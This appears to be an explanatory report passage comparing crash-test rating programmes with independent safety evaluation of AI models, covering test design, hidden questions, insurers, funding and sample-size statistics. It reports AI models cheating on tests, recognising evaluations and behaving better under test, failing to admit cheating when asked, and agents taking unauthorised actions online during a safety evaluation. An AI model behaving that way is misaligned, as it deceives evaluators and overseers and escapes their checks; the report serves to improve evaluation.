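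The clearest sign of influence comes from a review of one document, a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used its model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully.

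METR reached this view after reading five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then wrote a second review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Those changes would usefully correct how Anthropic justified its view of the risk, but they wouldn't necessarily affect how the company built or released its models.

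Companies have retreated from their most important promises, however. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.

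One reason the companies have for these changes is that if one developer stops and the others carry on, the most careful company may lose its influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that these offers depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under terms that others can verify, and nobody has defined what would trigger the pause or end it.

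The retreat had little effect on the grades. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company kept its overall C+ and still had the best grade for its framework. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, was much harsher than the grades in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. He said companies had abandoned commitments to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, and were now planning to release them even if this was demonstrably unsafe.

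## What carries over from crash ratings to AI and what does not

AI developers have weakened some of their own safety promises, so people who want outside pressure on them look for industries where such pressure has worked. Several have chosen car safety as their model. The comparison fits some parts of a rating programme's work but not others, and the parts it doesn't fit are not always the ones its critics expect.

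### The case for the comparison

Some of the strongest supporters of the comparison with cars want insurers to do for AI what they did for car safety. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out that insurers founded IIHS in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. They credit its ratings and its lobbying for airbags with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They write that AI is now "where electricity and cars were when they first appeared". An insurer profits by estimating risk accurately, so it has a reason to set standards, pay for safety research and inspect its customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist expect markets to adapt to AI faster than governments can.

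Their history gives the ratings slightly too much credit. IIHS issued its first crash ratings in 1995, 36 years after its founding, so these can't explain much of a decline that took a century. The writers also have a business interest. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers, and Trout consults for it. They do know the AI industry well. According to Fortune (2025), Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR.

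Bruce Reed makes a similar case on behalf of parents. In May 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute with an approach "modeled on independent crash-test ratings" (Common Sense Media (2026)). In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) hopes that testing the products children use and showing parents the results will start "a race to the top on safety". He calls this "evaluation, not regulation", which also describes IIHS's work.

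Reed's best precedent may be the hairdryer. After Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, introduced tougher standards in the early 1990s, electrocutions by hairdryer fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years. His example of children's pyjamas supports voluntary ratings less strongly, because those tests came from a federal agency.

### The case against it

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Benchmarks* that engineers know why a car survives a crash, but nobody knows why a language model gives a safe answer. Physics lets a tester generalise from one crash to others. They argue that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should therefore withstand one at any lower speed. A language model that answers one question safely may still give an unsafe answer to the next.

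They supported this with an experiment that took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, wrote each in 20 ways that changed only the formatting and instructions around it, and gave them to 11 models. Another model judged the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the version, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. Some of this variation must be chance, but about a quarter of the comparisons between versions showed a statistically significant difference. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures can't be applied to today's strongest models.

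Crash tests don't generalise quite as well as this argument assumes. A seat belt stiff enough for a violent crash can injure an older person in a mild one, and the Toyota RAV4 was strong on only one side. But a small change in speed usually makes only a small change in a dummy's readings, whereas capitalising a few letters in a prompt can get a model to give instructions it had refused to give. AI testers therefore need many more variations of each test than crash testers do.

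Others, including the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that insurers improve safety. Such sceptics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a more cautious work than the joint article, Trout (2025) accepts these examples and argues that insurance reduces harm only under certain conditions.

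### Choosing tests without a record of disasters

Crash programmes choose their tests from records of real crashes. For everyday AI harms, the AI Incident Database is a partial substitute for such records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the database's latest 300 entries. After leaving out minor harms and systems such as self-driving cars, it could sort every remaining incident into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence. Testers could draw scenarios from such a list.

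Evaluators couldn't rank models by counting incidents, because a popular model will appear in more incidents than an obscure one. Counting incidents per company would repeat the mistake of comparing the Corvette with the Volvo by deaths per registered car. Developers have much of the missing information in their usage records, and they could tell evaluators how many tasks of each kind a model had carried out without revealing what customers wrote.

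For the worst harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, testers have few or no cases. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), European evaluators start instead from historical data on the threat, such as data on biological weapons, and then measure how much an AI model adds to an attacker's abilities. Like an injury criterion, this measurement stands in for a harm that nobody has to suffer during the test. But while researchers could connect dummy readings to injuries through experiments and later through crash records, nobody can yet say with much confidence how much a given improvement in an attacker's abilities raises the chance of an attack. Trout and colleagues call good risk models for the most advanced AI a "critical component" that is missing.

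This calls for caution about what a rating means, but it is a poor reason to delay rating AI developers. Brundage and colleagues note that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Near misses can provide evidence earlier, as they do in aviation. If a model often cheats in tests, evaluators could check whether it also breaks rules more often in ordinary work. Agents carry out so many tasks that such a study might take months rather than the years crash researchers needed.

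### Getting hold of the model

IIHS can buy a car from a dealer without the maker's help, and testers can get access to a public chatbot in much the same way. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its researchers use child or teen accounts where possible, with the product's protections for young people switched on. They finish the assessment whether or not the company answers their questions.

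But the public product may not be the riskiest one. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved system and miss the others. A developer may also have internal research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public gets. Two customers can use the same model with different safeguards. Car makers create a similar problem when they sell some versions of a car without curtain airbags, but buyers can at least check the equipment list.

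AI products also change after the test. A company can relax a filter or give the model a new tool without changing the product's name. Geoffrey Fowler, who handles public engagement for the Youth AI Safety Institute, said AI is harder for parents to judge than earlier media because it isn't static (ThreatBeat).

Euro NCAP has rules for cars that change after they are rated, though they suit an industry whose products change more slowly. It asks makers every year to confirm that a rated car is still the same in the relevant respects, and ratings expire after six years, according to *How To Read The Stars*. An AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want its findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change. An AI rating would have to name the exact version and safeguards tested, and the developer would have to report changes as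 they happened.

Unreleased models are harder to test because evaluators need the company's permission and, if a model may have dangerous abilities, a secure place to work. Unlike a crash test, an AI evaluation can have effects outside the laboratory. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AI agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

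A rating can at least make a refusal visible. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with four overall ratings, the lowest of which means that assessors had inadequate access. The whole system gets that rating if there is just one stage of its life cycle that they can't properly examine. Euro NCAP similarly gives no points for parts of an assessment for which a carmaker withholds data.

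Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much of a result depends on trusting the company. The first matches the best current practice. The second relies more on confidential information and less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically possible. Labels like these would have been useful in American car ratings, where a check mark looks the same whether NHTSA tested the car or took the maker's word.

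Companies could test some unreleased models themselves if someone checked the results. Euro NCAP picks one of a maker's crash simulations at random, compares it with a physical result, and throws out the whole submission if the check fails (AutoTrader's *ANCAP*). An evaluator could likewise repeat a randomly chosen part of a developer's test. The same AI model can behave differently in two identical runs, so the evaluator would have to compare rates over many runs.

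Self-testing is dangerous without strong checks. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing had come to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

### Public methods and hidden questions

A crash programme can publish its protocol down to the permitted error in speed, because a maker that knows the protocol still has to build a car that passes. With an AI model, knowing the questions can be enough to pass, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private. Even if the developer does not cheat, published questions can end up in the text from which models learn.

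The best compromise is probably to publish the method, the scoring rules and some examples, but hide the questions used for scoring. Testers could regularly replace the hidden questions and publish the old ones, so that outsiders could judge whether they had been fair. Keeping a few hidden questions from one round to the next would help testers tell whether higher scores came from better models or an easier test.

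However, hidden questions don't stay completely hidden when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer receives every question. Testers can ask the developer to promise not to store the questions or train on them, or they can run the model on their own computers if the developer allows it. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that each question can be used for only one round.

The Youth AI Safety Institute plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. AI developers could benefit from these tests as car makers benefit from running crash tests in their own laboratories. But the questions in these public tests shouldn't also determine the rating. Common Sense Media itself warns that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm.

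*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI but did not release it publicly. There are good reasons to hide detailed questions about weapons, but hiding the whole method is much harder to defend, because outsiders then can't tell how demanding the evaluation is.

### When a model recognises the test

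A car's body responds to a crash the same way in a laboratory as on the road. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. The car industry's nearest example is Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did that on purpose, but an AI model could learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it.

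Evaluation awareness can have a large effect on a score. Suppose a model cheats in 4.1% of runs it takes for real work and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will cheat in 20% × 4.1% = 0.8% of all test runs. Gray Swan's scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra happen to be 4.1% and 0.8%. Nothing suggests that evaluation awareness explains the difference, but the scores alone can't rule it out. More runs wouldn't help, because they would only measure the misleading 0.8% more precisely.

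Asking the model whether it tried to cheat is not a reliable check either. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using ordinary customer accounts, copying tasks from real work and not announcing when they will test. They can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model behaves worse without them, the official score overstates how well it behaves. The most convincing check would compare test scores with monitored behaviour in real use, much as crash researchers compare ratings with injuries, but outsiders would need the developer's records. Because none of these methods can prove that a model mistook a test for real use, the ability to recognise tests weakens the comparison with cars more than any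 other difference.

### One crash, hundreds of runs

Programmes usually crash a car once in each test. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have to weigh the cost of a crash test against the information it provides. A single crash provides a lot of information. A single AI run is usually far cheaper but provides very little, because a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs has about a 96% chance of not cheating in any one of them.

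To compare two cheating rates, p₁ and p₂, testers can estimate the number of runs each model needs with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference between two equally honest models. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0079 + 0.0393) ÷ 0.033², or about 340 runs per model. In that many runs, testers would expect about three cases of cheating by one model and 14 by the other.

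The number needed depends heavily on how close the rates are. The table applies the formula to pairs of scores from Gray Swan's tracker.

| Models | Cheating rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 16,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 580 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 340 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 160 |

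Running one variant of each of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios five times would give 125 runs, with only about a 40% chance of distinguishing 0.8% from 4.1%. Three variants of each scenario would give 375 runs, just over the 340 required.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but a model that cheats once in a scenario will often do so again in the same scenario. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if runs in the same scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out the same way. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, 375 runs spread over 25 scenarios would contain about as much information as 99 independent runs. No number of further repeats in those scenarios would raise that figure above 125. Testers therefore need more scenarios as well as more repeats to find out how a model behaves across many kinds of work. Repeats are enough if they only want to compare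 behaviour in those 25 scenarios.

British government tests have the same limits. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks (14.1%), while Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If each model had 475 runs, that is enough to distinguish GPT-5.4 from Mythos Preview, which takes about 380 runs per model. Distinguishing the two Claude models would take about 7,200 runs per model.

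Rare disasters are even harder to rule out by counting failures. About 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, and a popular model may carry out that many tasks very quickly. Crash programmes avoid this problem by staging a severe crash instead of waiting for one in ordinary driving. AI testers can similarly have skilled attackers try to defeat a model's safeguards, but they then have to estimate how often such attackers appear in real life.

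A rating should therefore show how many scenarios and runs it is based on and group models whose scores are too close to tell apart. Broad grades would do this better than a ranking to one decimal place.

### Harm to people who didn't choose the product

Someone who buys a five-star car mainly protects the people who ride in it. Similarly, a parent who chooses a safer chatbot for a child mainly protects that child. But a person who uses a model to help make a weapon endangers strangers, who have no say in which model that person uses.

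This matters because, as Trout (2025) explains, customers hurt by a product can buy from someone else, so the market already gives the company a reason to be careful. The market protects outsiders much less, especially against rare catastrophes. Consumer ratings are therefore likely to work worst for the AI risks people fear most.

The closer precedent is pedestrian protection, which American government ratings left out for decades. A buyer could easily choose a highly rated car whose front was dangerous to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths rose during much of those decades, and an IIHS comparison found that the blind zones in front of six top-selling vehicles had grown over 25 years (Carrier Management).

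Euro NCAP's weakest-area rule dealt with this by making one rating depend on both kinds of protection, so a maker that wanted five stars to attract buyers also had to protect people in the street. Some AI assessments already work this way. In Common Sense Media's, a severe harm that happens often enough determines the overall rating, however well the product does in other areas. The Future of Life Institute instead averages its grades, so a company can partly make up for a failing grade on catastrophic risk with better grades elsewhere.

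Combining the two works only if buyers still want the top rating. A softer bonnet makes little difference to the driver, but a stricter safeguard may make a model refuse legitimate requests, and some customers will prefer a model that refuses less. Pressure would then have to come from somebody who cares about the outsiders, such as a government buyer or an insurer that has to pay for the damage.

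Insurers have stronger tools than rating organisations. They can charge more, insist on safeguards or refuse cover. Cyber insurers, for example, examine a company's security closely before insuring it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But IIHS had the backing of an established car insurance market, and there is no comparable market for AI. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns about the consequences.

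Trout concludes that the useful kind of insurance is unlikely to appear by itself. He suggests a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. This may well be a good idea, but it gives up the voluntary participation that made crash ratings an attractive model.

### Who would run the ratings and who would pay

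The Youth AI Safety Institute is the closest thing AI has to an early crash-rating programme. It tests popular products as customers receive them, doesn't need the maker's consent, gives companies no veto and publishes results that ordinary people can understand. When Hajdari (2026) reported on the project in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, it wasn't clear what a crash test for a chatbot would be, as the technology blogger Gruber (2026) also noted.

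Its published method partly fills that gap. For example, a product currently has to detect at least 95% of clear statements that a young user is in crisis. To be 95% confident that a product meets this standard, testers would need to run 59 such conversations with no misses, or more if the product missed any. Much of the rest of the method depends on the judgement of researchers and advisers, so a second laboratory might reach a different rating.

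Gray Swan's tracker also resembles a crash programme because it compares named models on the same tests, but it is written more for specialists than for families. The AI Safety Index mostly grades companies' policies and conduct. METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to a factory inspection than a crash test.

The children's institute differs from IIHS most in its funding. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as well as philanthropists, whereas no car maker funds IIHS. The institute keeps editorial control and bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board. These rules are sensible, but a funder could still stop giving after a harsh result.

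*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this danger, modeled on the German inspection system TÜV. TÜV began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Under the plan, AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

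Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. For a similar reason, Euro NCAP limits how often a brand can use the same laboratory. A company could still threaten to leave the fund, so the plan works best if leaving would be embarrassing or illegal. Koivula and Tlaie also admit that the comparison with car insurance weakens because AI risks, unlike car accidents, can be global.

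An earlier proposal would have made AI developers members of the organisation itself, alongside outside evaluators. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, worried that evaluators were too few, neglected some risks, and had trouble sharing knowledge. Their consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most and accredit the organisations that carried them out. Having developers as members might make access easier. But no car makers belong to Euro NCAP, and its first tests might have been much gentler if they had.

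### Aligning AI tests across institutes and countries

Crash tests became more alike partly because programmes could read and copy one another's protocols. AI testers have started to do the same. Fortune reported that AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, draws on the EU's AI Act, an American government framework for managing AI risk and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *MLCommons Releases a Proof-of-Concept Benchmark for Classifying the Safety of Generative AI* describes a shared safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons built and released in a trial version for comment.

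Governments have gone a little further by working together on tests. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. In another joint exercise, evaluators gave two AI agents tasks in eight languages, looked at each agent's steps as well as its final answers, and examined how well other AI models could judge the results. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, much as a car's speed-limit display has to work with each country's signs.

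The judging model deserves as much attention as the questions. Much like a crash dummy, it helps turn what happened in a test into a score. Two institutes that use identical tasks but different judges could give the same model different ratings. They could reduce this problem by checking their judges against a shared set of answers already graded by human experts.

Most testing is still far from that point. Brundage and colleagues found that standards were only beginning to develop and that evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts with individual companies. Reed counts a dozen national safety institutes but notes that they focus mainly on national security, so even close cooperation among them may do little to help a parent choose a chatbot. Results from different testers are also hard to compare. Gray Swan and the British institute both publish cheating rates, but one uses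 ordinary tasks and the other uses cybersecurity challenges, so two models that each score 8% on different tests aren't necessarily equally honest.

Fully aligning the tests would be a mistake for AI, as it would be for cars. Institutes could share simulated environments, graded examples and ways of reporting uncertainty while writing their own hidden questions. Developers would then find it harder to prepare for every institute's test, and a leak from one institute wouldn't spoil the others' tests. European practice already favours several independent checks on a model over the company's own assessment, according to Axios. But institutes in different countries can divide the work sensibly only if they know roughly what the others test, which is difficult while the American framework is unpublished.
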